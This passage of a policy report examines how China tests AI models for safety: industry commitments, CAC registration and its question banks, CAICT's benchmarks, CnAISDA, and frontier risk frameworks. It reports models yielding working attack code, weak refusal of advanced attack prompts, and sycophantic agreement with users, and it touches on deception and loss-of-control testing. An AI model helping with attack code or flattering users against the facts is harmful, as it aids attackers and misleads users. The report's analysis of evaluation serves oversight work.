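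AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) calls the Framework a second round of commitments and finds DeepSeek and other key companies "conspicuously absent" from it. This makes it sound as if DeepSeek had backed away from its earlier promise. Others reply that no company had signed the "second round" because it is only AIIA's work plan for the following period. They add that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they had carried out the original commitments.

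The Framework, as Secrss reproduces it, does not fully support either account. It begins by stating that it was launched by the members of CnAISDA, the network that presents itself as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute. Concordia AI lists universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks as CnAISDA's founding members, but no commercial developers. The published text has no list of company signatories, so the absence of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu is not evidence that any of them refused to sign.

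The Framework consists of seven commitments, written in the signatories' voice, which they promise to treat as a 行动守则 ("code of conduct"). It has no schedule and assigns no tasks, so it is not a work plan. The closest thing to a plan is in CAICT's accompanying statement, where CAICT says it will work with 签署企业 ("signatory companies") on disclosure and 测试验证 ("test verification") to put the Framework into practice.

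CAICT therefore seems to have expected the companies that signed the 2024 text to carry out the 2025 version as well. It does not say whether it asked them to sign again. In its January 2026 report, CAICT attributes the 22 signatures to the original commitments and mentions the Framework separately, without naming any signatories. Most likely, research institutions updated a text that companies had signed, and the companies' formal promises remained those of December 2024.

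The Framework does not add any outside testing. The first five commitments stayed the same. The revised sixth tells companies to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios", but it defines neither term and no longer mentions agents or robots. According to Concordia AI, Yu warned more specifically at the same event that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Under the new seventh commitment, on international cooperation, companies would share their experience of identifying and assessing risks. This could help foreign evaluators design better tests, but it would not give them access to a model before its release.

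### The six questions

| Question | Under the text of December 2024 | In practice, as reported up to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | A professional team, which may be internal or external | No outside tester in CAICT's or Concordia AI's account of the disclosures |
| Who chooses and pays? | Open, so in effect the company | No outside arrangement reported |
| At what stage? | Before every release or update | Companies described methods; no dates reported for particular models |
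| With what access? | Open | Not reported |
| Who decides on publication? | The company, which must disclose its practices but not its results | 18 companies published 43 practices through CAICT and AIIA |
| What follows from a bad result? | Nothing specified | No case reported; CAICT proposes outside checks on the disclosures for the future |

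## Testing by Chinese state bodies

No Chinese company promised outside testing in the December 2024 commitments, but the law already required a form of it. Before a company can offer a chatbot to the public in China, the CAC must test it and be satisfied with the results. Companies can also choose to undergo voluntary evaluations, mainly CAICT's. State testers have so far looked mostly at forbidden content, data protection and reliability, and much less at systemic risk.

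### Who has to register

The duty to register comes from Article 17 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI. It applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which covers practically all public chatbots and image generators. *SB 1047 with socialist characteristics*, by Bit Wise, draws on interviews from spring 2024 with Chinese lawyers who guide companies through the process. They said the procedures were poorly formalised and kept changing, so a company's experience could depend on when and where it applied.

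The number of registered services grew from 190 in August 2024 to 1,245 at the end of October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps had gone through a lighter procedure, 登记 (dengji), for products that only call a registered model through an interface. Local offices handle this procedure, which does not require companies to submit a safety assessment report.

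Registration applies to services, which leaves a large gap for open-weight models. *AI Safety in China* reported in 2025 that Chinese legal scholars, writing in *Science* with experts from Alibaba and DeepSeek, explained that China's rules exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. A developer can therefore publish a model's weights without registering them, and needs the CAC's approval only for the chatbot it builds on them. The same scholars suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because people could misuse open ones in extreme ways.

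### From self-assessment to registration number

Companies usually start with the algorithm registry, an older procedure from 2022 that Bit Wise calls largely a formality. The testing happens in a separate procedure for large models. The Guangzhou city government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, divides it into six steps:

1. The company notifies the provincial office of the CAC and receives the forms.
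2. It prepares its documents, which include a safety assessment report, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It assesses its own model and creates test accounts for the regulator.
4. It submits the documents and the accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model passes, the office forwards the application to the national CAC. If it does not, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model, following the office's feedback, and submits it again.
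6. The national CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out its own technical review. It then either issues a registration number or sends the company back to the start.

The company does the assessment in step 3 itself, and the guide does not require an accredited laboratory. But a market for outside help is developing. In June 2026 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state body, published a guide for firms that want an official qualification in AI security services.

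The company has to supply the regulator with some test accounts that have its additional content filters switched on and others that have them switched off. The regulator can thus compare the product that users will see with the model behind the filters, which many paid testers elsewhere cannot do. This is still black-box access, and the model retains any refusal behavior its developer trained into it.

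Bit Wise's sources disagreed about who does the testing. Some said that provincial offices run their own tests, while others said that these offices only forward documents to Beijing. Some lawyers reported that the CAC had outsourced tests to third-party agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. Without their names, outsiders cannot check whether these agencies also work for the developers.

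### Question banks and pass marks

Since 1 November 2025, these assessments have been based on GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. It is available in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). TC260 administers the standard, which, according to its introduction, supports registration, testing and evaluation. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and several other companies that must pass the test helped write it.

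The standard's 31 risks fall into five groups:

- eight violations of "socialist core values", from inciting subversion of state power to spreading pornography and harmful falsehoods
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and health
- two failures that matter in sensitive services such as medicine and finance, namely inaccurate and unhelpful answers

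An appendix describes how to test for them.

| Item | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on generated content | 2,000, covering all 31 risks; updated monthly | At least 90 percent acceptable answers, in a manual sample and an automated sample of at least 1,000 questions each |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, covering the first two groups of risks; updated monthly | At least 95 percent refused, in a sample of at least 300 |
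| Questions the model should not refuse | 500, updated monthly | At most 5 percent refused, in a sample of at least 300 |
| Blocked keywords | 10,000, updated weekly | None |
| Training data | A manual sample of 4,000 items for each type of data, and an automated sample of 10 percent | At least 96 percent acceptable in the manual sample and 98 percent in the automated one |

Companies must also leave out any data source in which more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy".

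The test includes questions that a model should not refuse, to stop companies from passing by making a chatbot avoid every delicate subject. These questions cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and also gender, age and health. A chatbot must answer almost all of them, and its answers must be acceptable.

These pass marks are better suited to controlling large volumes of ordinary content than to preventing rare disasters. The 90 percent mark is an average over all the risks. A bank of 2,000 questions must include at least 50 on each political risk, so a model could fail every question on one of them, lose 2.5 percentage points and still pass. This may be tolerable for insults or invented facts, but it would not be for instructions on making a nerve agent. The list of risks has no separate entry for weapons. A tester could count such instructions under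 terrorism or national security, but the standard does not require a question about them. Cyberattacks and loss of human control are also missing from the list.

The translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the regulator can enforce the stricter requirements, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models. Under the standard, a company need only reassess its model in-house after an important update.

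### What a refusal means

Angela Huyue Zhang and Matt Sheehan, scholars of Chinese AI policy, have disagreed about how strict the system is. Zhang cites lawyers who say that many companies only file their assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence. Sheehan argues that registration works more like licensing in practice, because regulators do not accept a registration until they are satisfied with the model. The Guangzhou guide fits Sheehan's reading better, since a company gets its number only after two levels of review.

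One lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to "fail" registration, because a company that does not pass adjusts its model and tries again. Some companies can be stuck in this cycle for a long time, and the delay may be as damaging as a ban for a start-up with a competitor already on the market. The CAC publishes only the successful registrations, so outsiders do not know how many models it has sent back or why. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45 percent of the country's 305 models had registered, but this is a poor guide to the failure rate, because universities and research institutes had built 60 of the 305 and may never have applied.

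The CAC also acts against products already online. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign, it dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to a July digest by the law firm Merits & Tree.

Even a firm refusal of registration only stops a company from offering the service to the Chinese public. The company can still launch abroad and continue developing the model. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed that a future AI law should let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of AI that poses extreme risks. His proposal suggests that registration does not clearly give the state this power already.

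### CAICT's voluntary evaluations

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and runs it with AIIA. For the 2026 round, companies registered products in the spring for tests in June and July, followed by certificates and published results. ChinAI lists five categories: the safety of models, development platforms, applications and infrastructure, and the use of AI for security work. The products range from coding models to AI smartphones.

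CAICT's best-known results come from 2025, when it tested 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". The tests covered faulty code as well as deliberate misuse, and *AI Safety in China* gives the main figures from the full results, which appeared that November:

- When the testers asked for attack code in ordinary language, people without expertise obtained working code in 32.7 percent of attempts. In 9.5 percent of the outputs, the code needed no changes to do real harm.
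- Against more advanced attack prompts, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time.
- When the testers gave the models existing code and asked for a malicious version, the models resisted in 53.7 percent of cases.

These results about a systemic risk are useful and unflattering, but they mostly measure how readily the models helped, not the most a skilled attacker could get from them. They also cover models from mid-2025, which are far behind GLM-5.3.

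In a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT also found that 6 percent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, which it called a "new type of content security risk". R1 displays its reasoning, so a filter that checks only the final answer would miss this material. Another Chinese reasoning model, which CAICT did not name, produced 200 percent more harmful output when testers tried to provoke it.

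The design of the 2026 evaluations is much broader. Version 2.0 of the benchmark, which CAICT released on 10 February, adds a "frontier safety" dimension that covers deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Two other new dimensions cover sectors such as energy and finance, and AI agents. The published results have not yet caught up with the design:

- Results for the first quarter concerned agents that run on users' own devices. They rarely produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse unsafe tasks reliably.
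- *AI Safety in China* noted that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark.
- The third-quarter test dealt with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should not. TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026) reports that 26 models gave in to users in 9.4 percent of cases on average, and the worst in 25.5 percent.

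Sycophancy is a real problem, and testing for it is harder than counting forbidden words, but it has little to do with weapons or loss of control.

#### Why companies take part, and what the public learns

CAICT may not have needed the companies' agreement for the coding tests, because the models were open-source and it could download them. For other products, it depends on companies volunteering, and ChinAI credits CAICT's partnership with AIIA for bringing them in.

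The developers probably take part because a certificate from a body under MIIT helps to sell AI to cautious customers, particularly state-owned ones. CAICT also helps to write national standards, so a company that works with it may learn early what regulators will want. A bad result does little damage, because CAICT anonymises most of what it publishes. In the coding tests it named the three developers, but customers could not look up each model's rating. Neither ChinAI nor *AI Safety in China* mentions any consequence for the two high-risk models.

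Anonymity has some merit, because fewer companies would volunteer for a public ranking and CAICT would learn less about the industry. But an average is of very little use to someone choosing between models or to a foreign government worried about one of them.

### The 2026 benchmark and the new standards group

On 13 July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, also under MIIT, began recruiting companies and experts to build another safety benchmark. The centre said that existing frameworks did not meet the complex needs of safety governance and that the industry needed a standard platform to help it comply with the rules. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will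 combine automated stress tests with human review to measure hallucinations, data leaks and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard, which the centre helped to draft. It will most likely turn the standard's list into a common set of tests. Each company otherwise builds its own question bank, so common tests would make companies' self-assessments easier to compare. The benchmark would not add systemic risks to the list, and none of the six dimensions is about dangerous capabilities.

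Changes to the list would probably come from TC260. On 20 March 2026 the committee announced WG9, a working group for AI safety. It had previously handled AI safety in a group that also dealt with quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. The vice-chairs come from four organizations: CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

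At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring mutual recognition of test results between countries. Four days later, TC260 published more practical priorities, including agents, guardrails, chatbots that imitate people, data protection and a system for grading AI applications by risk. Work on agents and guardrails could well reduce serious harm, but the list contained no test for biological, chemical or cyber weapons capabilities.

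### How far the tests cover systemic risk

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), a non-binding document, warned about weapons and about AI that might copy itself and seize control. It proposed testing systems according to their level of risk and registering those whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold. Such a threshold would bring powerful models under supervision even if no public chatbot used them.

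The countermeasures in version 1.0 are less developed than its warnings. Version 1.0 recommends that developers keep sensitive weapons data out of training and trace who uses their systems. For loss of control, it proposes little beyond emergency measures for AI in key sectors. It calls for developers to test regularly and write detailed reports, but does not call for anyone outside the company to do the testing or read the reports.

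Version 2.0, from September 2025, was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, according to Sheehan and Singer. It warns that criminals could use these models to train malicious ones, but the only remedy it proposes for open models is to assess more carefully how security flaws spread from one model to others. It also places human control at the top of its principles, suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations and calls for an AI safety assessment system. In a commentary quoted by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control a "major leap".

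TC260 issued version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the new version updates the risk classification and adjusts the countermeasures but keeps the basic structure.

The binding part of the system includes a national testing standard that mentions neither weapons nor loss of control. The authorities issued it seven months after TC260, the committee that prepared it, included both risks in its September 2024 framework. The standard also dropped a clause on long-term risks from an earlier technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (February 2024). TC260's September 2025 guide to emergency response has a similar scope. It covers harmful content, data leaks and attacks on AI systems, and classifies a model's sharing of hacking techniques as a content problem, but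 does not cover loss of control.

One possible reason is that 50 questions about ethnic discrimination are much easier to write than a reliable test of whether a model could help build a weapon, and a standard for more than a thousand services has to be easy to apply. Priorities also matter. Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. In its November 2025 report, CAICT ranks loss of control as a "medium-low" priority because it considers the danger very severe but unlikely in the near term. CAICT also observes that Chinese evaluations concentrate on domestic laws and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks.

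State-backed researchers have some of the necessary skills. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners published PACEbench, which tests whether models can break into realistic computer networks. The seven models tested completed some simple tasks, but none got past real cyber defences. The paper recommends the method for assessments before deployment, and the CAC could in principle add something like it to registration. The cost would be modest if the CAC tested only a small number of the most capable models.

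### Independent of the developer, but not of the state

The CAC, a censor, tests whether models produce only what the Party permits. MIIT, CAICT's parent ministry, is responsible for growing the industry that CAICT evaluates. Critics can reasonably object that neither is a neutral judge of danger. A state that wants its companies to overtake American ones has a reason to be lenient toward a model that is politically compliant but dangerous. Sheehan and Singer find that China currently gives more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in both rhetoric and practice.

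The reply is that third-party evaluation requires independence from the developer, and the CAC meets this requirement because it did not build the model and the developer cannot dismiss it. American and British state testers also serve their governments, and few people consider their results worthless for that reason.

This reply is right that registration is a form of outside testing, but it does not establish how informative the results are. The British and American institutes publish at least some findings about named models, which others can check and dispute, while the CAC publishes only a list of names. A registration number therefore shows a foreign user that a Chinese service satisfied the regulator, mostly on content, but shows almost nothing about whether the model could help with a cyberattack. CAICT is less independent of developers in one respect, because its evaluations depend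 partly on companies that choose to take part.

### The six questions

| Question | Registration with the CAC | CAICT's evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The company first, then provincial and national offices, possibly with unnamed contractors | CAICT, at least once together with Ant Group |
| Who chooses and pays? | The law determines the tester; who pays any contractors is not public | CAICT sets the tests and companies apply; fees not reported |
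| At what stage? | Before public launch; in-house reassessment after important updates | After release for the 15 coding models; varies for other products |
| With what access? | Black-box, through accounts with and without the company's filters | Publicly available models in the coding tests; not reported for others |
| Who decides on publication? | The CAC, which lists only successful registrations | CAICT, which anonymises most results |
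| What follows from a bad result? | No public launch until the company fixes the problem; no effect on published weights | No certificate, presumably; no other consequence reported |

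## The proposal for a Chinese AI safety institute

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The British and American institutes also test frontier models. China's declared equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which eight Chinese institutions launched at the Paris AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025. It has mostly held meetings, and no model tests of its own appear in accounts of its work up to mid-2026. The most detailed Chinese plan for frontier testing is a risk management framework that CnAISDA member Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI.

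### How China came to have a network

In 2024 the United States was preparing the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes, and China did not want to be left out. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that foreign contacts told the Chinese side it needed its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Some leading Chinese experts then began pressing the government to create one.

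Several Chinese panellists had already welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024, according to *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). In July the Communist Party's Third Plenum, which sets economic and social policy for five years, called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". AI Frontiers reports that many observers expected this to mean an institute that would test frontier models.

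But different parts of the bureaucracy wanted to control the institute, and would-be institutes appeared in both Beijing and Shanghai. The ten-member international network met in San Francisco in November 2024 without China. Individual Chinese experts attended some of the sessions, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025).

The government eventually settled on an association of existing institutions:

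- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to MIIT, as CAICT does

Singer and colleagues explain that a network of existing organisations let the government avoid choosing one over the others and postpone deciding who should regulate frontier AI. This fits Sheehan's account of a bureaucratic contest. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations.

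No commercial developer is a member, but Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, spoke at the Paris launch in his role as a Tsinghua professor.

#### The promoters and the ministries

Tsinghua is the centre of the network and provides the network's address and telephone number. Two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, are among CnAISDA's main promoters. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who also works at Tsinghua, became the network's public champion.

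Yao and Xue seem sincerely concerned about severe risks. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Both had also signed international statements on extreme risks before CnAISDA existed.

The network's legal status is less clear. Fu wrote that the network had government support, and AI Frontiers reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) publicly confirmed this. Sheehan's contacts told him that CnAISDA sits under the NDRC, although it is not formally part of the government.

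The NDRC, China's economic planning agency, has coordinated AI policy between ministries since ChatGPT appeared and leads the national programme to spread AI through the economy. CnAISDA therefore has a powerful backer, but one whose main role in AI policy is to promote the technology.

### What the founding texts promise on testing

In Paris, CnAISDA presented six proposals for international cooperation, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in English and Chinese. None of them commits the network to testing models or calls for Chinese developers to give it access. They describe testing mainly as something that countries should organise together.

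The English text proposes expert panels for "global AI risk identification and assessment", while the Chinese text more specifically assigns them 测试评估 ("testing and evaluation"). The English text is firmer on limits. It calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese text calls only for 预警 ("early warning") and does not mention thresholds.

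Another proposal is that the international community should be able to stop the distribution (分发) and operation of dangerous models. The Chinese term could easily cover the release of open weights, but the text doesn't specify who would judge a model dangerous, or how anyone could stop its distribution once the weights were public. The text also proposes that countries that lead in AI help developing countries with "safety testing and validation platforms".

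At the launch, Xue said CnAISDA's role was to represent China in dialogue and collaboration with safety institutes around the world, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which Xue heads at Tsinghua. In a newspaper article about the launch, Fu defended open-source models. She conceded that they may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems.

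### What CnAISDA has done

In July 2025 CnAISDA added its name to the industry's revised safety commitments and held panels at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In March 2026 its experts joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, a foreign organisation (I-AIIG, 2026).

Its most relevant event for outside testing was a closed workshop on evaluation, standards and cooperation, held in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea. Yao presented a Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation, and argued that "reproducible evaluations" build trust. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for rating how mature an organisation's safety capabilities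 are.

These were the members' own projects. The organisers announced that CnAISDA itself would continue to advance research on frontier safety evaluation, promote standards and support international dialogue. Research on evaluation methods does not require any developer to hand over a model.

The record on each of the usual functions of a safety institute is thin:

- **Tests:** Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from mid-2026, states that the network does not test or evaluate models, though several members do. CAICT runs its voluntary evaluations under its own name.
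- **Standards:** The network has promoted standards, but TC260 writes the national ones. I-AIIG's account of the July 2026 workshop mentions no standard issued by CnAISDA.
- **Staff and budget:** AI Frontiers found neither in October 2025. Singer and colleagues give the British institute's annual budget as £50 million and its full-time staff as more than 100.
- **Foreign agreements:** I-AIIG reports exchanges with foreign visitors but no agreement with a foreign institute. American officials, including those from CAISI, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community by mid-2026, according to Asia Society.

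Cooperation abroad has mostly gone through individuals and member institutions. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming. Yao, Xue and Shanghai AI Laboratory's Zhou Bowen sat on the steering committee for *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a joint statement of research priorities. They took part as individuals, so their participation does not bind CnAISDA or China.

### National commitment or diplomacy

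Much of the evidence suggests that CnAISDA serves mainly to represent China in international diplomacy. China created it after learning that it needed an institute to join an international group, launched it in Paris and gave it an English-only website. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the government probably supports it mostly because it wants to take part in global discussions.

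On the other hand, a purely diplomatic body could have had a less contentious agenda. CnAISDA's founding text covers catastrophic and existential risks, whereas France and India did not mention that advanced AI might be hard to control when they announced their institutes in January 2025. In April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues see this as a sign that the network's experts may be influencing the leadership, though the summary does not mention CnAISDA.

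AI Frontiers proposed a reasonable test of these views, which is whether CnAISDA takes on more work inside China. That would be stronger evidence of serious concern among China's leaders, but there was little sign of it by mid-2026. The more important domestic step that year was TC260's new working group on AI safety, whose chairman, Zhou, is also listed as an expert on CnAISDA's website. Some people in CnAISDA's network are therefore gaining influence over testing through another institution.

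CnAISDA is better described as a diplomatic project than as a real commitment, the case for which rests on its experts and member institutions. It has not achieved much diplomatically either. China is still not part of the international network of government evaluators, and Beijing has since backed another organisation, WAICO. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported WAICO's founding members in July.

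Asia Society argues that the Chinese and US governments both separate technical expertise from the authority to act on it. In the United States, officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publishing its evaluations. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models. Asia Society finds that CnAISDA has good relations with leading Chinese laboratories but is far less involved with them than CAISI is with these companies.

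After Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026, China announced a government dialogue with the United States on AI. Asia Society expects the talks could push Beijing to concentrate frontier testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA's members and give those members more power. That arrangement would be much closer to the institute many people expected in 2024.

### The institutes in Beijing and Shanghai

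The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, is a local body led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. DigiChina dates its launch to September 2024, while Asia Society dates it to February 2025. September 2024 is more plausible, because DigiChina was already describing the institute on 6 February 2025. The February date may refer to its formal establishment under the academy.

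Beijing-AISI is not a member of CnAISDA, although Zeng is one of the network's listed experts. Singer and colleagues write that Beijing-AISI works like a safety institute for the city and appears to evaluate Chinese models. In February 2026 its researchers published *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for frontier risks that they present as a basis for both evaluation and governance. Neither a benchmark nor a city institute can require a developer to submit a model before release.

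Zeng also co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a November 2026 report with unusually direct recommendations on testing. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends dangerous-capability evaluations and red-teaming before deployment, with capability thresholds set in advance. It also calls for countries to coordinate verification, so that outsiders can check whether developers keep their safety commitments.

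Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, among others. However, the report carries a notice that it does not represent the position of any individual, institution or country, so their involvement is not evidence that these companies accept outside testing.

According to DigiChina, a similarly named body was established in Shanghai in July 2024. It is also outside CnAISDA, and neither DigiChina nor Singer and colleagues attribute any model tests to it. Shanghai's best-known frontier evaluations come from the much larger Shanghai AI Laboratory.

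### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. They offer it as a template for developers, and it has no legal force. It covers six stages, from identifying risks to governing them, and sorts models by two kinds of limit.

A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching one. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper by the laboratory's researchers, had proposed yellow lines, partly to complement Anthropic's safety policy. Models below the yellow line would need only basic tests, and those above it much more rigorous checks.

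The two lines create three zones. Developers can release a model in the green zone with standard precautions. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and authorisation. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should restrict its deployment and possibly its further development. The red lines in version 2.0 cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control.

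For biology, one red line in the first version is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). To see how close a model is to that line, testers use question sets such as WMDP-Bio, which covers hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers laboratory research. These tests are easy to repeat on many models, but a high score does not prove that a model could guide a novice through real laboratory work.

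#### The first results

The laboratory and Concordia applied the framework to Chinese and foreign models in July 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven risk areas. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow lines for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. AI Frontiers calls the work a significant step for China and notes that the testers used software from the British institute.

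These tests show that a CnAISDA member can do frontier evaluations and publish the results, but they are now old. The reassuring result on cyberattacks came a year before GLM-5.3 and its successes in Irregular's tests. The laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), also came before GLM-5.3.

#### What it asks of outside evaluators

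*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that the governance rules in version 2.0 concentrate on a developer's own risk committees, review boards and lines of responsibility. It is a companion to version 2.0, which Concordia and Zhipu published in November 2026. The companion was written because many of the safeguards in version 2.0, such as checking users' identities and filtering their requests, stop working once anyone can download the model.

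The companion adopts the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 but applies them more strictly. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after further training. One skilled team can remove the safeguards and republish the model, and ordinary users can then download the unsafe version. An open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

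The companion goes further on access than the Seoul text or the Chinese industry's commitments. Tse and colleagues write that audits of open-weight systems require full access to the weights and the model's internal states. They also call worst-case tests, in which testers train the model for harmful tasks, "a necessary step for open-weight release".

How much outside scrutiny a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models:

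| Capability of the open-weight model | What the companion recommends |
|---|---|
| Above the closed frontier | The most intensive testing before release, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| Equal to the closed frontier | Standardised evaluation protocols and shared safety guidance |
| Well below it | Simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry |

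The reasoning is that a model adds little risk if people can already get the same capabilities elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with the stricter thresholds, which are based on the assumption that open weights are riskier than a closed model with the same abilities. Under this scheme, a developer that catches up with the best American model without surpassing it would not need a third-party audit.

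It is also unclear who makes the comparison. For example, GLM-5.3 narrowly leads Fable 5 on CyberGym, which may or may not put it above the frontier. Tse and colleagues do not specify who should choose or pay an auditor, or whether the auditor may publish. A model that crosses a red line should not be released until it passes another evaluation, but no outsider can enforce this.

#### Who has adopted it

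Shanghai AI Laboratory uses the framework for its own evaluations, and DeepSeek has also used it. Zhipu's position is harder to classify because three of its employees helped write the companion, but the document contains no promise that the company will follow it.

The companion is nevertheless the closest Zhipu has come to the safety framework it promised in Seoul. It includes limits and a rule for suspending releases, both of which the Seoul text required. To fulfil that promise, Zhipu would still have to adopt them as its own rules and explain how it applies them to its models.

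Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged release, writing that Zhipu published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their source is Zhipu's announcement of 14 August, two weeks before the weights came out, so it is evidence of the company's plans but cannot confirm that it completed the evaluations.

### The six questions

| Question | CnAISDA | The open-weight companion framework |
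|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | No tests of its own reported; some members test models separately | The developer, with a third-party auditor for models above the closed frontier |
| Who chooses and pays? | No arrangement in the founding text | Not specified |
| At what stage? | None set | Before release, with monitoring afterwards |
| With what access? | No right of access to any model | Full access to weights and internal states for audits |
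| Who decides on publication? | No rule; members publish their own work | Developers should publish documentation; no rule for auditors' findings |
| What follows from a bad result? | Nothing specified, and no known power to stop a release | Restricted or staged release in the yellow zone, suspension in the red zone; no outside enforcement |

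## How much safety testing Chinese developers have published

Nine leading Chinese developers released 857 AI models between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and published safety test results for 31 of them. SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, published this count in October 2026.

The count gives a good idea of how much an outsider can learn about the safety of Chinese models from their developers. It does not show that the companies broke their promises, because the Chinese industry's commitments of December 2024 require them to disclose safety practices, not test results, and the count begins more than three years before any of them made a promise.

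### What SemiAnalysis counted

The nine companies are Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Zhipu. SemiAnalysis looked for specific results tied to a named model. According to ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the Reuters report on the count, tests of any of the following qualified:

- harmful or toxic output
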